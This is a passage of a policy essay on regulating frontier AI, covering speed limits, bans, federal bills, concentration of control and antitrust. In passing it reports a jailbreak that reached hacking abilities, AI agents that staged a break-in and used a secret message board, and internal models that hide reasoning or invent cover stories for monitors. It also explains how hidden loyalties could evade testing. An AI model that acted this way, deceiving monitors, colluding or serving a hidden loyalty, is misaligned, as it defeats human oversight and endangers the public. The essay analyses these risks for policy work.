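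Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown summarizes press reports that made the problem sound more serious. According to those reports, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including the ability to write working attack code.

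The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both models. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 was due back worldwide on July 1.

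Commerce's legal authority for the order was doubtful. The department relied on a 2018 export control law, but in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It was also unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected that the government was targeting the company, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

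The episode is good evidence that the government can take a model off the market within hours, but not that it can pick the right model to remove. It also did little to stop anyone from building stronger AI, since Anthropic's American staff could keep training new models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

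### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban, whether permanent or until conditions are met, has five premises:

- Continuing to build stronger AI is gravely dangerous.
- Lawmakers can define a line that developers must not cross.
- Inspectors can tell whether a developer has crossed it.
- Foreign developers will accept the same line or stay behind it anyway.
- The benefits lost are smaller than the risk removed.

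### How likely the danger is

Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, the two estimates imply that superintelligence built within a year would have about a 30% chance of leading to one.

Two other researchers discuss the timing in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself very far on a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo expects that it can, by finding more efficient ways to use those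 chips for research. Erdil says this would mean something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks there is too little evidence to expect it.

Erdil's lower estimate, a 20% chance of an explosion, still leaves a serious danger. If the 30% chance of losing control after an explosion also applied here, Erdil's estimate would imply a 6% chance of losing control before 2029, and a 50% chance of an explosion would imply 15%. The 30% is also in dispute. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed how well powerful AI would treat people, and how much it matters that today's AI is mostly nice. If an explosion led to a takeover only 5% of the time, Erdil's estimate would imply a 1% risk. All these figures are personal judgments, with no past cases to check them against.

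Even if the danger is grave, now may not be the time to act. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and one argument in the discussion was that people still would not understand what was at stake. A pause that expired before the public saw the point of it would be hard to repeat. Christiano thinks waiting is worse, because slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be costly and painful, and the people in charge might not notice in time that things were going wrong. His argument is better if progress is likely to be sudden, but clear warnings would strengthen Erdil's case for waiting.

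### Where to draw the line

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a limit that nobody can test until someone has built the AI it forbids, so a law would need a sign that appears earlier. Altman and Brockman suggested one in OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that AI companies should accept "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

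To measure progress, OpenAI favors perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words and the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the words that actually come next. Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose each word from four equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity.

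Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, which makes it attractive for a shared standard. But a developer can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and can easily make a model's score look worse than it is. The memo also suggests setting the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do, which is much closer to the danger but harder to measure.

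The memo leaves out most of what a law would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the memo does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the memo a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that loosens as safety methods improve is still a limit at any given time. But it would need an enforcer, and Altman and Brockman do not name one.

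Amodei's waiting period applies to any work that uses the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, so it doesn't require a definition of recursive self-improvement. He describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. It ranges from using AI to filter data and speed up chips' arithmetic, which companies have done for years, to an AI building its successor with no human involvement.

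Lawmakers would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities". If the law required a wait after any five-point improvement on a capability index, a company could train five models in a row, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. Capability tests and waits like these are workable limits, but none of them matches the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable.

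### Whether inspectors could check

Some restraints would be much easier to verify than others. Christiano's pause on algorithmic progress would be the hardest, because researchers can think of a new training method without running anything, or test one in a small experiment. Inspectors would have to establish that thousands of people were not thinking of better methods, or at least not testing them.

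To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know which model did which piece of research. With access to company records, they could find this out. Mixed cases would be difficult, such as when engineers use the new model to write a programming tool for a product and then use that tool in research.

Lifland would instead cap the compute companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei still prefers checkpoints tied to what a model can do. A compute cap is cruder, but inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether a model is safe. Because the science of judging safety is so immature, a cap is probably the better choice for a first law.

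According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR, an outside group, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic cooperated with METR, but an inspector would need legal powers to get the same access from an unwilling company.

### Foreign rivals

A ban by the United States alone could leave the most dangerous work to someone else. To see when it would still be worthwhile, assume that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if an American company leads when AI becomes most dangerous, and 20% if a foreign developer leads. Assume also that there is an 80% chance of an American lead. The total risk without a ban is

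0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

Suppose the United States bans stronger AI and no other country does, so that a foreign developer is certain to lead. If nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 20%. But foreign developers would probably take longer without American models to copy, and researchers could use the time to find better safety methods. The ban reduces the risk only if the delay brings it below 12%.

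This result depends heavily on how much more dangerous a foreign lead would be than an American one. If foreign developers were as careful as American ones, both risks would be 10%, and any delay that made AI safer would help. The result also depends on how likely an American lead is without a ban. If that chance were 50% instead of 80%, the total risk without a ban would be 15%, and the foreign risk would only have to fall below 15% for a ban to help.

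Amodei also opposes a ban because of what an authoritarian state might do with AI that works perfectly. If a foreign lead without a catastrophe is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the expected harm from a foreign lead is 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 28% of a catastrophe, and the expected harm without a ban is 13.6%. A ban that guaranteed a foreign lead would then be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe under it were below 4%.

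The table applies the simpler version, which counts only catastrophes, to several policies. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Policy | Chance of a US lead | Risk under a US lead | Risk under a foreign lead | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| US-only ban, and the delay makes foreign AI no safer | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| US-only ban, and the delay halves the foreign risk | 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
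| US pause that fails to win a treaty and then ends | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Modest US speed limit | 75% | 8% | 20% | 11% |

Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.

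In the example, a failed attempt at a treaty raises the total risk from 12% to 14%, because the United States loses part of its lead. If a treaty would cut the risk to 3%, trying for one is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 18%. That is a fairly low bar, but a treaty that China secretly broke would be worse than no treaty.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be needed. There are some small signs of cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

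But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, three export control bills that Mowshowitz lists. These would help keep China behind, which makes an American slowdown safer, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, suggests a way to restrict chips and still give China a reason to negotiate. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and admit other countries willing to meet its standards. China would have something to gain by agreeing, although it might see the offer as a demand to join on American terms.

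Better security would help under any of these policies, so Christiano's condition for ending a pause is worth meeting even without a pause. If China can steal the weights of the best American model, the United States does not really have a lead that gives it time to work on safety.

### What a delay would cost

If AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, as Amodei believes, people would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the AI that a law held back would have prevented a third of those deaths, or 20 million for each year of delay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion deaths. A one-year delay would then prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if it reduces the risk of such a catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 2.5 points.

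If a catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, these figures rise to 2.5 points for one year and 25 points for ten. So a short pause is fairly easy to justify, but a long ban is justified only if the danger is very large and the ban removes most of it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, since everyone's death would also prevent all later lives. A ban on stronger AI would also leave people with existing models, which can do a good deal of medical research.

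### What a waiting period would achieve

A waiting period has a more modest aim and would cause a correspondingly small delay. Lifland's group modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days beginning in January 2027, with the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. In the group's median estimate, the wait would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain and come from a group that expects very fast progress.

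A fixed wait also limits how often AI can help build its successor. A 60-day wait allows at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The rule would have little effect while new models take many months to build, but a large effect if AI cut that time to a week.

As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, which would allow 26 rounds a year. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. But the postponement may have improved security. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work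 and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI were six generations from escaping control, a 14-day wait per generation would give humanity 84 more days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. The principle is attractive, but it assumes that no rival would build such AI first and do worse. A law would remove much of that problem, because every American company would have to wait.

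### Proposals for federal law

Amodei would put the waiting period in a wider law. His second essay has five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed private organizations test every frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company has to admit them.
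- **A speed limit:** Companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** Companies improve safety and security as their models become more capable.

He also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In June, he compared AI to aircraft and asked only for a power to block releases, limited to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The July break-in happened during an internal test, which supports the broader power. But that power is also easier to abuse, because officials would be deciding what a company may do in its own laboratory. Lifland expects many disputed judgments but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

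By early December Congress had three serious bills to consider, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
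|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

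None of the bills would ban superintelligence, and only SAFE AI has a speed limit. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If that happens, they would start too late. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so on its own it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

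### Whether regulation would protect the big companies

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about the fixed costs of compliance, which weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is an extra 0.05% for a company with a $40 billion annual compute budget, 10% for one with a $200 million budget, and 50% for one with a $40 million budget. Sacks also argues that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

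The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models above a threshold of training compute. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the requirements in an earlier version varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run can probably afford $20 million for compliance, so a high threshold answers most of Sacks's objection about costs. It does not fully address custom models, since a small business may adapt a model that another company trained with enormous compute. Congress would have to specify which of them is the developer.

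A waiting period would do little to protect the leaders, because it would restrict the company with the best new model while its followers could keep using whatever they had to catch up. A licensing system is more open to capture, because established companies would know the regulator, supply many of its experts and have years of experience with its tests. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against MONITOR than against Amodei's waiting period.

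Companies could also use a blocking power against each other. According to reports summarized by Mayer Brown, the Fable 5 order came after another American company warned officials. That company may have been sincere, but a power that can remove a competitor's best product for 18 days gives every company a reason to report its rivals. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and those would also have to guard against companies using the power to hurt competitors.

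Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't think complying with it should shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite, so these positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, though Congress may not write the bill he describes.

Support from large companies is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". An executive might say this to keep out start-ups, or because he was frightened of AI. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who also run large companies, both opposed a coordinated slowdown.

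### How a law differs from a private pact

A law would bind American companies that refuse to join a pact, including Meta, as well as companies founded later. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei writes. But Congress cannot stop a company in Beijing from training a model, although it can restrict what that company sells in the United States. A private pact could in principle include foreign companies, if they were willing to join and their governments allowed it.

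Lawmakers are also more accountable than executives who agree on a pact. Voters can remove members of Congress, and courts can review what an agency does, while the executives answer mainly to their shareholders. Government action can also be secret and unexplained, as with the Fable 5 order, but Congress could prevent much of that by requiring an agency to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow a quick appeal to a court.

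Companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey a statute limiting AI development, and the government could punish those that disobeyed. If companies instead made an illegal pact to slow down, they could not ask a court to enforce it. An order based on a strained reading of an old law is vulnerable to legal challenge, as the lawsuit over Fable 5 shows, so a speed limit would be much easier to defend in court if Congress clearly authorized it.

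A law is harder to correct than a pact. Companies can leave a pact as soon as they see it was a mistake, but Congress has to vote again to change a law, and AI may have changed a great deal by the time it does. Lawmakers could let the agency adjust the length of a wait, as Amodei suggests, and have the whole law expire after two or three years unless they renewed it.

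## Concentrated control of AI and the part secrecy plays

A limit on the pace of AI development, whether the companies agree to it or Congress imposes it, still leaves someone in control of the strongest models. How many people share that control depends on more than the number of companies.

### Sellers, chips and decisions

When a market has few sellers, customers have little choice and usually pay more. Control of compute is separate from control of the AI market, because a company can own data centers without selling AI. AI companies rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which could in principle cut them off. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expect Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because the two companies earn more from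 each chip than other buyers do and can outbid them. Economies of scale in training, scarce chips and, eventually, self-improving AI all favor a few giant companies, and neither man could identify anything that would offset this.

Control of AI can be concentrated whether there are many sellers or few. If twenty companies resell the same model, customers can shop around, but its developer still decides what the model will refuse to do. A single seller might have to follow rules that a legislature made and courts enforced, which would give many people a say. In June, a few Commerce Department officials took Claude Fable 5 away from all its users with one letter, although the department neither sells AI nor owns the chips.

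### What a market index misses

Economists often measure concentration among sellers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose four companies have 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the market for frontier AI. The index is

30² + 30² + 25² + 15² = 900 + 900 + 625 + 225 = 2,650.

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal companies score 100. Under the Justice Department and FTC's 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If the two smallest of the four companies merged, the index would rise to 3,400, and the agencies would probably object.

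But if all four agreed to improve their models more slowly, the index would stay at 2,650. They would still have separate customers and might still compete on price, but they would act as one company on the pace of improvement, and one company would score 10,000.

The index also leaves out models that nobody sells. Suppose one of the two largest companies stops serving customers and uses all its chips to improve its own AI. If its customers move to the other three companies in proportion to those companies' size, the index rises to about 3,570. That figure excludes the company that left, even if it has the strongest AI in the world and is using it to trade shares or design drugs. An index of compute would at least include this company, if anyone outside it knew how many chips it had.

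### How a small group could seize power

A few people might use AI to take over a country, which is a graver danger than high prices, a harm governments know how to deal with. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe AI that replaces the people a ruler depends on, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case rests on how people have seized power before and on what AI may soon be able to do.

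Rulers need soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI did those jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse. Current AI is much closer to replacing office workers than soldiers or police. It could sift intercepted messages or run a hacking campaign long before it could replace an infantry unit, so a would-be dictator still needs a great many armed people. He would also need the AI to obey him. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders, but that safeguard depends on who controls the training.

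A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally until it has a chance to serve the person it is secretly loyal to. An executive or a few engineers could train one, and an army or a ministry might install it without knowing about the loyalty. Testers could easily miss it, because if the loyalty shows in one conversation in a million, testers who run 100,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A model that helps build its successor could also pass the loyalty on by tampering with the training data. Still, the plot would be hard to carry out, because the conspirators would have to hide it from their colleagues and could not rehearse it much without risking exposure. It would be easier with a model that only the company used, because fewer people would be looking at the model.

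Exclusive access to the most capable AI would let a small group plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than anyone who might oppose it. The danger depends on how far ahead the group is and for how long. The leading companies are close together today, so conspirators inside one of them would face rivals with similar tools. Recursive self-improvement could give one company a much longer lead. Even then, the group would have to turn the AI's good advice into power over people, while the state could cut off electricity to its data centers or arrest its leaders.

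A head of state would have fewer of these difficulties. A president commands the army and the police and needs only their obedience, whereas a chief executive would have to defeat them. AI loyal to a president could carry out orders that officials would refuse. A government could also compel a company to build a hidden loyalty into a model and forbid its staff to talk about it, or demand exclusive access on grounds of national security. To a small extent the US government already has such access, since Anthropic and OpenAI told it about weaknesses in cryptography that they have kept from the public. The companies had good reasons, but the same information could help an agency read private messages.

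Officials who oversee AI companies therefore guard against only some of the people who might abuse AI. A company can check a government by refusing to cooperate, but that check is weak if the government can have the company's best model switched off within hours.

A human seizure of power would probably also make it easier for AI to seize power for itself. To manage without human helpers, whoever seized power would have to give AI systems wide authority and remove the people who could have stopped those systems.

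### The gap between private and public models

Exclusive access starts with the internal-public gap, which is how far a company's best private model is ahead of its best released one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release these models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use or stop training new ones. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

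Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart of Anthropic's public and internal models to measure the gap between them. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 after allowing for the time when Fable was unavailable. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if a smaller group had access earlier.

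The gap in points is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the delay before release. A three-month delay creates a gap of 3.5 points if models gain 14 points a year, 7 points if they gain 28, and 14 points if they gain 56. So as AI speeds up research, the gap grows even if the delay stays the same.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the delay may also grow. Before a company can release a model, it has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and train the model for ordinary jobs such as making slides. This work takes time away from AI research and does little to advance it. Releases could also become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of workers. Revenue from today's customers would also seem small compared with the rewards of reaching superintelligence first.

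*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel, who cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness in support. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. That use presumably includes ordinary office work as well as research. If these investor estimates are roughly right, customers already get less than half of Anthropic's compute.

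Competition has so far kept the gap between AI companies' internal models and their released ones from growing much larger. OpenAI could not hold back a far better model for long without losing customers to Anthropic. If the two agreed to delay their releases, neither would have to worry about losing customers to the other, so the pact would tend to concentrate control of AI further.

### What outsiders get to see

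METR, the group that helped investigate the July break-in, has produced the best outside evidence on how much AI helps a company build AI. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews, examined data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

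Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to the tests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that many of the tests have clear right answers, so the result may not carry over to more complicated work. The researchers were nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

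Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race, but it would justify withholding almost anything interesting about how a leading company does its research.

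Anthropic's August risk report is a small example of what the public can miss. The company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was consistent with the private one but left out most of this uncertainty.

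Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Outsiders still learned far more from it than they know about most companies.

Companies may also be less careful with models that only their own staff use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often left internal models without safeguards. In a 2025 report, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned that a misaligned model used internally for AI research could corrupt later models, and that a company could gain great power from AI that nobody outside knows about. The July break-in came to light because Hugging Face noticed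 an intruder. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard about it.

### Patel's release rule

Patel wants companies to release a model before they use it to build the next one. Amodei's proposal would have them wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model, while Patel would have them wait at least 90 days after its public release. Companies could take as long as they needed to make the model safe before releasing it, and the public version could have extra safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if its sister model Fable was already available to the public.

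This would slow development more than Amodei's version. If a company needs 60 days to prepare a model for release, the wait for each generation grows from 90 days to 150, which cuts the maximum number of rounds of self-improvement in a year from four to two.

Patel's main premise is that building a successor is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model. He concludes that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it with that job either. He compares doing so to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. The comparison works well for a misaligned model, but a model can also be too dangerous to release because it is obedient and some of the public would ask it for a biological weapon. Anthropic's engineers would not, so such a model might still be fit for research within the company.

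Patel answers that any problem a company must solve before release must also be solved before self-improvement. If its monitors cannot catch a model helping a terrorist, he argues, they cannot catch a group of agents poisoning the training data either. This is only partly right, because watching millions of strangers who keep inventing new tricks differs from watching agents in the company's own data center. A company can also inspect its staff's work more closely than its customers'. But companies do not always use this advantage. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents used a secret message board without anyone stopping them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is close to Patel's view.

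He also expects public use to show people what the models are like, which would help researchers improve alignment and alert governments to the danger. AdamYedidia finds most of the essay convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public period is good evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. Patel would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up, but then the public would never see the model do the work that worries him most. The people who spoke to Mills also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the monitors. Such a model might behave well for 90 days even if it were unsafe.

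The rule works much better against exclusive access. A company could not get several generations ahead of the public in secret, and its rivals and the government would have a fair idea of what its AI could do. The rule would not help against hidden loyalties, and could spread a disloyal model to more users before anyone found out.

Companies would also have reasons to abuse the rule. Because the clock starts at release, a company in a hurry might skimp on safeguards or charge so much that almost nobody used the model. A law would have to specify how many people must have access, and under what terms, before a release counts. Followers could distill each model as soon as it came out, which would shorten the American lead if they depend heavily on copying. An agency that could block releases would also decide which models a company could use in its research. The government might also exempt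 its own secret models.

Brinton had proposed a simpler rule a week earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their research. The rule would end much of the secrecy and cost companies little revenue. But a company could release a model and start using it to build the next one the same day, and Brinton accepts that the rule would not be enough to pace development.

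Some of the people who spoke to Mills would instead keep the strongest AI inside the companies for good. Customers would access it through products for business, science and other fields. This would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on a public model, but a few executives would then decide which diseases and whose problems the best AI worked on.

### Few developers or many

Some people defend concentration because a world with many frontier developers is dangerous too. In his interview with Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz says a group that is far ahead can accept some inefficiency, does not have to worry about a more ruthless competitor, and can keep AI out of parts of life that people want to run themselves. But that group then decides for everybody. If no group is far ahead, nobody decides, and competition pushes people to hand more and more of civilization over to AI until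 they can no longer compete with it. "None of these decisions are good," he says. He thinks people who understand the danger of concentrated power tend to reject it without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the problem of competition.

A small number of developers is easier to supervise. If each company needed as many evaluators as METR sent to Anthropic, four companies would need ten people and 20 companies would need 50, and few people have the skills. Fewer developers may also race less, since adding teams usually raised the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a regulator that oversees only one company depends on that company for nearly everything it knows about the technology.

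Adding developers makes a catastrophic accident more likely but makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose each developer has a 0.5% chance of causing such an accident and a 5% chance of having leaders who try to seize power. Suppose also that each rival has an independent 50% chance of stopping such an attempt. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. An attempt by any one developer succeeds only if all *n* − 1 rivals fail to stop it.

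| Developers | At least one accident | At least one successful seizure of power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Two developers are hardly safer from a seizure of power than one, because twice as many people might try it and each has only one rival to stop them. Four developers is the safest number in the table. But if each developer also had a 2% chance of an accident, a single developer would be safest, and the total risk would rise steadily from 6.9% with one to 18.4% with ten. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say how many developers there should be.

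The calculation also treats each developer's chance of an accident as fixed, although a more crowded race might make everyone more careless. An agreement to slow down could reduce that danger. But rivals who meet regularly, share their secrets and depend on each other's restraint may be slower to notice or resist an abuse of power by one of them. If none of them would resist, having four companies instead of one would add no check on abuse and would increase the number of companies that might attempt it.

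## Government action to prevent an AI cartel

To keep rivals independent, the government could sue under existing law to stop them from agreeing to slow down. The case for doing so has four premises:

- A joint limit on improvement deprives users of better products.
- A private limit answers to no voter or court.
- Talks about safety can spread to prices, wages and data deals.
- Independent rivals expose one another's failures.

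### What users would lose

Competition has been bringing users better models quickly. In *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, Casper (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson calling the rivalry among developers "pretty ferocious". Ferguson pointed to near-weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The cost of a slowdown to users grows faster than its length. Suppose competition would add $100 billion a year to the annual value that users get from AI, and a pact halves that growth. After *t* years users get $50*t* billion a year less than they would have, and their total loss so far is

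½ × 50*t* × *t* = 25*t*² billion dollars.

A one-year wait costs them $25 billion and a two-year wait costs $100 billion, and the losses continue after the pact ends until the companies catch up. The companies might also raise prices, because no member would fear that a rival was about to release something much better. A joint wait of a few months is therefore much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

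The objection is that some of the lost improvement is dangerous, and much of that danger falls on people who never bought the product. A limit on models that can break into other companies' computers takes little from someone who uses AI to write letters, while a limit on all improvement blocks better medical advice along with better hacking. The premise is therefore a strong argument against a general slowdown but a weak one against limits on specific dangerous capabilities.

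### Who could overrule a private limit

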